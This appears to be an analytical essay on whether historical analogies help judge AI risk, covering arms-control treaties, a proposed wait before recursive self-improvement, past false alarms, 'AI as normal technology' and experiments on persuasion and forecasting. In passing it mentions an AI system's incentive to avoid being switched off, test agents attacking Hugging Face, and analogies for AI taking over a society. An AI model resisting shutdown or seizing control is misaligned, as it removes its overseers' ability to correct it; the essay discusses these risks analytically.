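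SALT also had a weakness that matters for AI. Its first agreement, in 1972, limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides' arsenals kept growing as they fitted more warheads. A limit on computing power could fail in the same way, because better methods let developers build a stronger model with the same number of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem by proposing a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Limits on research would be far harder to verify than limits on chips, which can be counted much as launchers were.

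Some people expect China to cheat on any AI treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, predicted in July that the United States would obey an AI agreement while China ignored it (NIPP, 2026). It compared this to German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. Germany did evade Versailles, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention that banned such programmes.

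These examples, like Miller's list of disasters, leave out agreements that worked. The biological weapons convention had no inspections, but the 1987 missile treaty did, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under it. Inspectors were not enough in Germany. They left in 1927, and nobody enforced the Treaty of Versailles when Hitler openly rejected its limits in 1935. The record is therefore a much better reason to distrust agreements without inspection or enforcement than to distrust agreements in general.

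### A control rod for AI

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a delay that would not depend on China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for American legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that he compares this waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using its own frontier models this way, with an exception for safety work.

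A control rod absorbs neutrons, so that each round of fission causes fewer reactions in the next. The waiting period instead lengthens the time between rounds, as late neutrons do in a reactor. Without them, a round of fission would take about a thousandth of a second. If each round were 0.1% larger than the last, the reaction would go through 10,000 rounds in ten seconds and grow by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. But a little under 1% of the neutrons from uranium emerge late, typically after several seconds, which stretches the average round to roughly a tenth of a second. The reaction then goes through only 100 rounds in ten seconds and grows by about 10%, which gives operators time to move the rods.

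By this comparison, a waiting period would give people time to react but would not by itself reduce how much each model improves on the one before. They would still need the equivalent of a control rod, an authority willing to refuse permission for the next step. Amodei's proposal includes something similar, since a qualified agency could extend the wait. Reactor operators can measure how fast a reaction is growing, but researchers have no agreed measure of how much one AI model speeds up the creation of the next.

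A control rod slows only the reactor that contains it, and a slowdown in one country need not slow AI development elsewhere. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make superintelligence safe, and the history of nuclear weapons provides no estimate of that.

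## Do past false alarms show that warnings about AI are exaggerated?

People have often predicted that a new technology would ruin society or that the world was about to end, and many of these predictions were wrong. The American preacher William Miller convinced tens of thousands of followers that Christ would return by 22 October 1844. In 1910 some people bought pills to protect themselves from the tail of Halley's comet. The famine forecasts that scientists made in the late 1960s also failed. Sceptics point out that warnings about AI, like these predictions, involve a disaster due in the listener's lifetime, confident leaders and a demand for sacrifice now.

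The best version of this argument is that a convincing warning is weak evidence of danger, because people have also produced convincing warnings about harmless things. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten described similar reasoning about the complaint that young people are getting worse. If adults have always complained in the same words, whatever the young were like, then the complaint isn't evidence either way, and we need to measure the young instead. Applied to AI, this reasoning removes one reason for alarm but doesn't show that AI is safe. Anyone who accepts it has to judge the danger by examining the technology rather than counting warnings.

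The value of a warning also depends on how often people warn about real dangers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 technologies are catastrophic, and that people warn about 9 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Then 99 of the 108 warnings are false. But a technology that people warn about still has about an 8% chance of being catastrophic, compared with 1% for all technologies, which is good reason to investigate. If people warned equally often about both kinds, the chance would be 1% with or without a warning. We can't tell from a list of false alarms which of these situations we are in.

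### The "coffeepocalypse"

In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discussed an online thread which argued that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe. He called this the coffeepocalypse argument and tried to find a reading of it that made sense. He thought that, taken literally, it was no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

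People who use the argument may mean that most technologies don't go wrong, but Alexander objected that they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. They may instead mean that prophecies of doom always fail. But the forecasts about overpopulation and cooling were that many people would die, not everyone, and events on that scale have happened, including the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One commenter said that someone they knew would reply that nobody had predicted those events far in advance. That is a fair answer, because the argument is about how reliable warnings are, and a disaster nobody foresaw doesn't show that warnings are reliable.

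Alexander then considered whether the coffee story could teach humility as a counterexample. It refutes anyone who thinks that every feared disaster happens, but hardly anyone thinks that. He compared it to telling someone who doubts they will win the lottery about a past winner. The doubter already knew that some people win and is still right to expect to lose.

The story may instead be meant to remind listeners of many similar cases, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so suggest that people are biased towards worry. Alexander answered with cases where people worried too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. The reminder is useful only if the sceptic can show that needless panic is more common than ignored danger. Similarly, correcting for a bias towards worry requires showing that it is stronger than the bias towards ignoring unpleasant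 problems.

In Alexander's last reading, the coffee story is one small piece of evidence among many. Someone who argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine may mention that it has good tanks, without claiming that tanks settle the matter. How much this example should sway a listener depends on how the speaker chose it. If the speaker was looking for Russian strengths, it shows only that Russia has at least one, but it counts for a little more if the speaker picked an aspect of the war at random. The coffee story would likewise count for something if it came from an unbiased survey of past worries, though he thought direct evidence about whether a thing is dangerous would matter much more.

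Alexander noticed that he had liked an argument of the same form, Stuart Russell's story about Rutherford dismissing atomic energy. Russell uses that one failed denial to suggest that people who call superintelligence impossible may also be wrong. By Alexander's own reasoning, the Rutherford story proves as little as the coffee story.

The coffee story isn't a good example of a false alarm. Rulers feared that people would plot in coffeehouses, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution. Charles II of England ordered the coffeehouses closed in December 1675 but withdrew the order within days. In July 1789, two days before the fall of the Bastille, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a crowd to arms outside a Paris café. Whether the warning was false depends on whether it was about coffee itself or about the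 people who gathered to drink it.

### What did Alexander's readers reply?

The most useful reply on Astral Codex Ten was that Alexander had set aside one reading too quickly. If the rule isn't restricted to technology, the commenter wrote, it could be that most threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain from you believing them" never materialise. People reason this way about salesmen, often sensibly. This reasoning explains why sceptics so often mention that AI companies profit from the idea that their products are immensely powerful. But people who deny a danger may also stand to gain, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades casting doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Some of the people who warn about AI and some of those who offer reassurance are selling the same kind of product, so the rule doesn't favour either side.

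Others thought the argument was about experts. A story in which experts were humiliatingly wrong makes people trust the next expert less. One commenter objected that the coffee thread had blamed kings, queens and sellers of alcohol, who weren't experts on coffee. Another accepted that powerful people with little understanding of a subject often start panics, but said this couldn't explain the concerns of Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are leading AI researchers. This commenter thought their closest precedent would be the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it. However, a warning requires expertise in forecasting a technology's effects on society, which is different from expertise in building it.

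Past predictions about AI are a better guide than past warnings about coffee. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the second point. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, while most observers were surprised that flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health. People who warn about AI may therefore be right about what the systems can do but wrong about how they will affect society. Such mistakes can make a forecast too reassuring as well as too alarming.

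### An AI messiah?

The political scientist Ryan Briggs (2022) makes the religious version of the argument in *The AI messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200. The man says we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly, and will die or worse if we don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for large investments in AI safety have the same form. Since every earlier claim of this kind has been wrong, he gives such arguments almost no weight, and he doesn't think surveys of experts who already believe them should change his mind.

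A commenter asked why warnings about AI should be grouped with religious prophecy and offered three other warnings for comparison. In 1942 a physicist says atomic weapons are coming. In January 2020 a doctor says a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec ruler that strangers have landed on the coast, and some priests suggest a god has returned. The ruler dismisses this because the priests have been wrong before, and the Spaniards destroy his state. The commenter thought European conquest was at least as good an analogy for AI as Christianity, because small groups with better technology and knowledge had overwhelmed large societies. There might even be more cases of sudden invasion than of predicted apocalypse, in which case the base rate would favour drastic change.

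Historians now think the story of the returning god was mostly a later invention. The larger problem is that Briggs counted predictions and asked how many came true, while the commenter counted invasions. A list of invasions doesn't show how often people predicted one that never came. A fairer comparison would use warnings that a much stronger power was about to arrive. At least one such warning was correct, since the Dutch told Japan that Perry's ships were coming.

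Briggs replied that he meant any claim that a godlike being will soon arrive and bring either paradise or destruction. That definition is precise, but the claims it covers may not be independent. The same commenter doubted that messianic stories are common outside Christianity and related religions. If a hundred preachers took their predictions from one book, their failures are strong evidence against the book, but they count as something closer to one failed forecasting method than a hundred.

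Neither side can settle the question by insisting on its own reference class. Grouping AI with the gods assumes that the powerful being is imaginary, while grouping it with the conquistadors assumes that the being will exist and have aims of its own. Another commenter tried to avoid this problem by asking what we would think if the man could show that prayer worked, that it worked better every year and that companies had made billions from it. We would then take him seriously, whatever had happened to earlier prophets. This comparison separates AI from every failed prophecy, because AI is real and improving. But it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, since prayer could work whether or not the god was dangerous.

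Briggs later said he would separate two claims if he wrote the post again. He still thought the messianic predictions were very likely wrong. But he suspected that people used religious language about AI because they came from cultures full of it, and he warned against becoming complacent because of this.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer reassurance that doesn't depend on failed warnings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They don't claim that progress will stop then, but they compare trying to predict what comes afterwards to trying to foresee computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

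The comparison with electricity is mainly about factories. Electric motors were available in the 1880s, but they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor, because they could then spread the machines out in the order the work required. This change required new buildings, new methods and managers who understood them.

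In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, early users learn what it is good for, and organisations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better models remove few of the limits on the later ones. American air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the enormous cost, because institutions are hard to reform. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene.

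Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes their argument that slow spread also limits how fast AI itself improves, because each round of progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. It also raises the possible objection that a system trained to be a superhuman programmer might pick up general skills and then advance in other fields with little feedback from users.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to overturn most estimates of what AI can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the obstacles to building and using powerful AI are largely outside the technology, so a better design won't remove them. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin improving itself. The history of the electric motor can't settle this dispute, because no motor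 could redesign the factory around it. If an AI system could plan the reorganisation of a firm and persuade its managers to carry it out, the cause of the long delay in the 1920s case would be weaker, though the system would still have to deal with regulators, unions and builders.

Some critics object to the word "normal". The post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could hand most big decisions to AI systems, which doesn't sound normal. He and Kapoor say they would have preferred the title "AI as Technology" but feared that readers would miss the contrast with superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but because AI is abnormal and countries need to build up defences against it.

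### Has AI spread slowly?

The early figures on use mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a better product can sometimes remove a barrier to use quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months, because it leaves out the following year, when ChatGPT apparently added only another 100 million.

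They also cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, which included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't measure how quickly people are adopting the more capable systems of 2026.

Poor reliability may be one obstacle to wider use. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, which proposes that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. A firm can't hand a task to an agent that usually succeeds if nobody can tell when it will fail.

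The evidence about capability is harder to interpret. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By 2026 Anthropic was using its own frontier models, after a 14-day wait, to help build new ones. This is still far from a process that runs without people, and there is no agreed measure of how much the models speed up the work, so it neither confirms nor refutes their claim. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for detecting when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field.

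Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that humans did not evolve to get the best possible score in a forecasting contest, so there is no reason to think they have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training, not on biology alone. They also think that vastly more computing power gives a machine little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. This claim is more useful than a comparison with electricity because contests between AI systems and trained teams with simple software could test it.

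Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, slow adoption isn't evidence of safety. They say their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that a reader can accept one without the other. Their case for safety is that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and the history of factory electrification isn't evidence for that. The attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for the claim that risks arise at deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent able to reach the internet is deployed in the sense that matters. In that case, some deployment happens inside the laboratory, long before hospitals and factories have time to adapt.

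### Catastrophes that leave no record

Sceptics sometimes say that people have predicted the end of humanity many times and it has never happened, but nobody would be alive to look back on it if it had. Suppose there are 1,000 safe worlds and 1,000 dangerous ones, and each invents ten powerful technologies. Each technology has a 1% chance of killing everyone in a safe world and a 20% chance in a dangerous one. About 904 of the safe worlds and 107 of the dangerous ones survive all ten. The survivors in both groups have the same record of ten inventions and no extinctions, so a historian in a dangerous world would find the past just as reassuring as one in a safe world.

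Philosophers disagree about what those historians should conclude from their survival. Some think the historians can conclude nothing, since they could not have observed anything else. But about 89% of the surviving worlds are safe, which suggests that a survivor probably lives in a safe one. The philosopher John Leslie defended this reasoning with the example of a prisoner who faces fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being shot dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If Leslie is right, our survival is some evidence that past technologies were not very likely to kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that differs from them in a relevant way.

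The effect also hides only catastrophes that kill everyone. If a technology had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would have recorded it. Sceptics can therefore argue better from the rarity of very large accidents than from the fact that humanity has survived, provided that a technology able to kill everyone would usually cause smaller disasters first.

### The Year 2000 problem

Successful warnings can look like false alarms afterwards. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten complained that people who deny climate change cite the ozone layer and the Year 2000 computer problem as disasters that experts wrongly predicted. The ozone layer is a fairly clear example of a successful warning. Scientists found in 1985 that the layer over Antarctica was thinning severely, governments agreed two years later to limit the chemicals responsible, and the layer has slowly begun to recover.

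The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a program might read 2000 as 1900. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander argues that programmers around 1970 could have foreseen the trouble with little effort and spared their successors a rush in 1999. The computer scientist Bob Bemer did publish a warning in 1971, but few people acted on it. Companies and governments eventually spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

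The year 2000 bug was real. In 1997 the tills of a grocer in Michigan crashed when customers used credit cards with expiry dates in 2000. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. These failures show what unrepaired software could do, though neither came close to causing a collapse of society.

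We can investigate whether the repairs prevented a catastrophe by looking at people who made few of them. Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and had few serious problems. One of Alexander's commenters remembered expecting substantial damage because roughly half of small businesses had done nothing. It didn't happen, and he said he still didn't know why. Another commenter suggested that small firms used standard software which the suppliers had already repaired. If so, these firms benefited from other people's repairs, and their experience doesn't show what would have happened without any. Countries that started late could also copy repairs that others had worked out, and some relied less on computers.

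The Y2K warnings about faulty software seem to have been right, and the warnings about collapse exaggerated. A third commenter recalled that even in late 1999 some people had elaborate arguments for why nobody could fix the problem in time. Imperfect repairs would have been enough to prove them wrong. Counting Y2K as one false alarm, or as one disaster averted, hides the difference between the two kinds of warning. Defenders of a warning also can't credit prevention every time nothing happens, because then no warning could ever fail. They need a comparison with places where people took no precautions, or a measurement like the one that showed the ozone layer thinning.

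### What would a fair sample need?

A fair sample of past warnings would have to include several kinds of case that sceptics and worried people usually collect separately.

| What people did | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a warning | The harm occurred | Doctors objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s, and it poisoned people for decades |
| Ignored or rejected a warning | Nothing happened | Opponents sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, fearing it would create a black hole |
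| Acted on a warning | The harm was limited | Governments restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone |
| Acted on a warning | The danger was not real | The United States vaccinated over 40 million people in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came |
| Received no effective warning | The harm occurred | AIDS spread for years before doctors recognised it |

The compilers of a sample of past warnings would need to choose their sources before knowing what those sources contained, for example by taking every warning of mass death in certain journals and newspapers over a fixed period. They would record who made each warning, the reasons, the date and the size of the predicted harm, so that nobody could later treat a forecast of a billion deaths as a forecast of some deaths. People who didn't know the purpose of the study should judge the outcomes. The sample would also need a category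 for warnings whose predicted dates haven't passed.

Ignored warnings give the clearest evidence of whether forecasters were right, because nobody took precautions that could have changed the outcome. But people tend to ignore less plausible warnings, so studying only ignored warnings would make forecasters look less accurate than they are. To learn whether warnings help tell dangerous things from harmless ones, researchers would also have to count harmless things that nobody feared, which is much harder than finding past warnings in newspapers.

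According to Astral Codex Ten, no one has shown whether needless panics outnumber ignored dangers, and it may be impossible to do so. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner did part of this work in a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (European Environment Agency, 2013). They examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had cited as false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four really were false alarms, including the 1976 swine flu. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still unsure about it.

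Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms is good evidence against trusting a ready-made list of them. It doesn't show what share of warnings come true, because they started from cases that critics had already chosen. They also counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it, which excludes fears that people ignored. The volume that contains their review is also biased, since most of its other chapters describe warnings that officials should have heeded sooner. None of the 88 cases was a prediction that a technology would end civilisation.

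## Do historical analogies persuade people, and do they improve judgement?

An analogy can change what people believe without making their beliefs more accurate. Researchers measure persuasion by comparing people who have seen an analogy with people who haven't, but to measure accuracy they also need to know how events turned out. Studies of accuracy have therefore mostly used ordinary forecasts about strikes, company takeovers and foreign crises. There are more experiments on persuasion than on accuracy, and some suggest that a comparison can influence people without their noticing.

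### Reminders of two wars

For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave 42 political science students a description of a fictional crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. The essential facts were the same for everyone, but he varied minor details to bring different wars to mind. In one version, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall and refugees fled in boxcars. In another, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during the Vietnam War, and the refugees fled in small boats. Students reminded of the Second World War recommended more forceful intervention than those reminded of Vietnam. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when he asked how closely the crisis resembled either war.

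Because the crisis was fictional, nobody can say which group gave the better advice. But the name of a meeting hall has no bearing on whether an intervention would work, so better reasoning can't explain the difference between the groups. Experience may not protect people from this mistake. Gilovich also asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players, and they gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. These samples are small, so they give only a rough idea of the size of such effects.

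The psychologists Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, summarise research that helps to explain Gilovich's result. People tend to recall a past case because of surface resemblances, but once they have a case to consider, they are better at comparing causes and ignoring superficial details. In a debate about AI, the speaker usually supplies the case. Listeners may then compare it with AI sensibly, but they are still relying on the speaker's choice.

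Listeners can also accept the same comparison and learn different things from it. In the two days after the Gulf War began in January 1991, Spellman and Holyoak asked 122 students to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to match the other leaders and countries with those of the Second World War. Forty-one couldn't match the United States, President Bush or both. The researchers focused on 42 students who showed a basic knowledge of that war. Of these, 21 matched the United States with itself and Bush with Roosevelt, while 13 matched the United States with Britain and Bush with Churchill. The other eight mixed the two patterns.

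Churchill opposed Hitler early, whereas the United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it, so the two patterns could suggest different policies. The conquest of Mexico is ambiguous in the same way. A speaker who compares AI to Cortés probably means that humanity is like the Aztecs. But a listener who thinks mainly about rivalry between countries may see their own country as Tlaxcala, and conclude that it should ally with AI before its enemy does.

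### Do analogies win support for a policy?

Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested explicit historical comparisons on 4,444 Americans in three experiments. Participants read about an American president responding to a crisis in 2030, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Some read that the president justified a strong military response by citing the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Others read about the same response with no justification. On average across the experiments, an analogy raised the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points.

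Comparisons with Munich, the Cuban Missile Crisis and the Bosnian War all favoured the president's policy and won support for it. In a crisis with Iran, the president ordered a limited strike on nuclear sites and cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to overthrow the government. Neither comparison had a clear effect. Blair and colleagues think this is because both were arguments against a policy the president had rejected, not for the one he had chosen. If they are right, an analogy with the fall of the Aztecs may convince people that AI is dangerous without winning support for any particular law.

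The analogies improved people's opinion of the president more than their opinion of the policy. The share who credited the president with qualities such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history rose by 14.2 points, while the share who expected the policy to succeed rose by 7.8. A speaker who mentions the East India Company in a talk about AI may likewise seem well informed even if the comparison is poor.

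In the third experiment, Blair and colleagues kept the president's reasoning about Taiwan much the same but changed its source. The president said that giving way would encourage China to seize more land, and presented this as a lesson of Munich, a gut feeling or the conclusion of government experts. The lesson of Munich persuaded more people than the gut feeling did, but the researchers couldn't detect a difference between the lesson of Munich and the experts' conclusion. This suggests that history has no great advantage over other respectable reasons, though it doesn't prove that history and expert advice are equally persuasive.

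Blair and colleagues expected comparisons with failures to be more persuasive than comparisons with successes, but found no evidence that they were. One description of the Bosnian War emphasised the people who died because America acted late, and another emphasised the lives America saved. The researchers acknowledge that most earlier studies, many of them on domestic policy, found that analogies had weak effects or none. Their own experiments did not test whether the president was right, so an analogy that won support could have won it for a bad policy.

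### The virus and the beast

Experiments on metaphors show how easily such effects can disappear. In the best-known one, a 2011 study by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, everyone read the same crime statistics, but crime was described to some as a beast and to others as a virus. About seven in ten of those who read about a beast proposed stricter enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

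In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues published four follow-up experiments to Thibodeau and Boroditsky's study, adding a version with no metaphor. In two of them, the researchers also asked for people's opinions before the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original study, and reported new experiments in which the metaphors still made a difference.

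Stone cites work by Thibodeau and Boroditsky among the evidence that metaphors are "highly persuasive", but this exchange doesn't support a claim that strong. The effect is probably small, because it depends so much on the wording of the options and the year of the study. A historical analogy may be more persuasive than a single word because it includes an outcome, but tests of it also need a version without the analogy.

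### Tests of arguments about AI

The most direct test of arguments for AI risk is *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), by Nathan Young and Katja Grace. It surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate. The arguments came from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. None of the ten is based on a historical event, although one mentions nuclear weapons in passing.

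In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate before and after reading the arguments, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. Across the survey, the average estimate was 24% before people read anything, and the arguments raised it by only about 1.3%.

The survey included a control argument claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. A commenter pointed out that it may just be a good argument about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. These answers suggest that people can call an argument compelling without accepting its conclusion.

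A fall in someone's estimate doesn't show that an argument failed, either. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It is based on median risk estimates of between 0.4% and 5% from several expert groups, and a commenter noted that anyone who began with a higher figure would naturally move down towards the experts. The argument would have persuaded them, and their new estimate might also be more accurate.

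In the first round of the survey, each argument appeared with counterarguments beneath it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In later rounds, which left out the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. If people respond similarly to historical analogies, a speaker who lists the differences between AI and a past conquest will persuade fewer listeners, even though the listeners will have a better basis for their opinions.

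The survey also allows a very rough comparison between historical and abstract arguments. The "second species" argument, which Carlsmith also uses, starts from the historical fact that humans came to dominate other animals. The argument about "competent non-aligned agents" is close to the abstract argument. Both ranked in the middle, below arguments about people misusing power, dangerous new technologies and the speed of change. But 500 people divided among eleven arguments leaves only about 45 for each, too few to put much weight on the order.

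Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* voted on whether they found each argument compelling. One reader was surprised that expert opinion came last. Another replied that expert opinion isn't what makes AI dangerous, and that better reasoning was available. The voters chose to take part, on a forum where many people already know the arguments, so the result is weak evidence of what the public finds compelling. A reader of AI Impacts' blog objected more generally that the ratings don't distinguish "existential risk is possible" from "is likely". Someone who thinks a historical conquest shows that existential risk from AI is possible, but not that it is likely, couldn't express that view in the ratings.

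In 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers and discussed two abstract claims with them: that a highly capable system may not do exactly what its designers intended, and that it would have an incentive to avoid being switched off. Five or six months later, about half reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and people may misremember why they changed their minds. In a separate pilot study, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 researchers to rate introductory readings on AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces written for people in their field to more philosophical ones. This suggests that an argument can put off specialists without putting off everyone, and the same may be true of historical analogies such as stories about conquistadors.

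In a much larger 2025 study, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about present harms such as bias, which still worried them more. Like the study of warnings by Hou and colleagues, this one doesn't isolate the effect of a historical comparison.

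None of these studies gave one group a historical case and another an abstract argument for the same claim about AI. The claim that history alienates listeners less than abstract argument therefore rests on anecdotes. Researchers could test it by giving two groups passages of equal length that support the same conclusion, such as that a small system could gain control of a large society. One passage would use the conquest of Mexico and the other general reasoning. A third group could read an account of the conquest that doesn't mention AI. Researchers would need to ask participants separately whether a takeover is possible and how likely it is. They could also correct a factual error in the history a week later and see whether people who had relied on it changed their minds.

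### Structured analogies

Psychologists have better evidence that past cases can improve forecasts. Daniel Kahneman worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools, and asked each member how long the team would take to prepare a proposal. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced colleague to recall similar projects. The colleague said that about 40% of those teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The colleague had already known about the other projects but hadn't used them until Kahneman asked.

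Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, turned this kind of questioning into a procedure with five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, lists the outcomes it could have.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, ideally at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as they can, without yet considering how close they are.
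4. Each expert lists similarities and differences, rates the similarity of every analogy from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome with one on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen beforehand, such as taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

Green and Armstrong believed that experts have useful knowledge but are poor at combining it, so the experts don't make the final forecast. Green and Armstrong also suspected that people working on their own stop searching as soon as they find an analogy that supports their view.

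Green and Armstrong tested the procedure by asking experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, which were disguised where necessary. In a 2004 draft of the same paper, they report the share of correct forecasts for each conflict.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% | 27% |
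| Professional players demanding a share of revenue | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee contesting the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Manufacturer deciding whether to invest in new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Manufacturer proposing a deal to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Two countries in dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses demanding higher pay | 33% | 73% | 57% |
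| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The unaided experts did little better than chance. Undergraduates scored 29% on such conflicts, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* (2007). Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Experts who discussed the problem with others were no more accurate.

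The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is modest. The study covered only eight conflicts, and the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the two methods at random, and the analogies took more work, so the experts who completed them may have been more diligent. In the telephone takeover, nearly everyone who used analogies was wrong.

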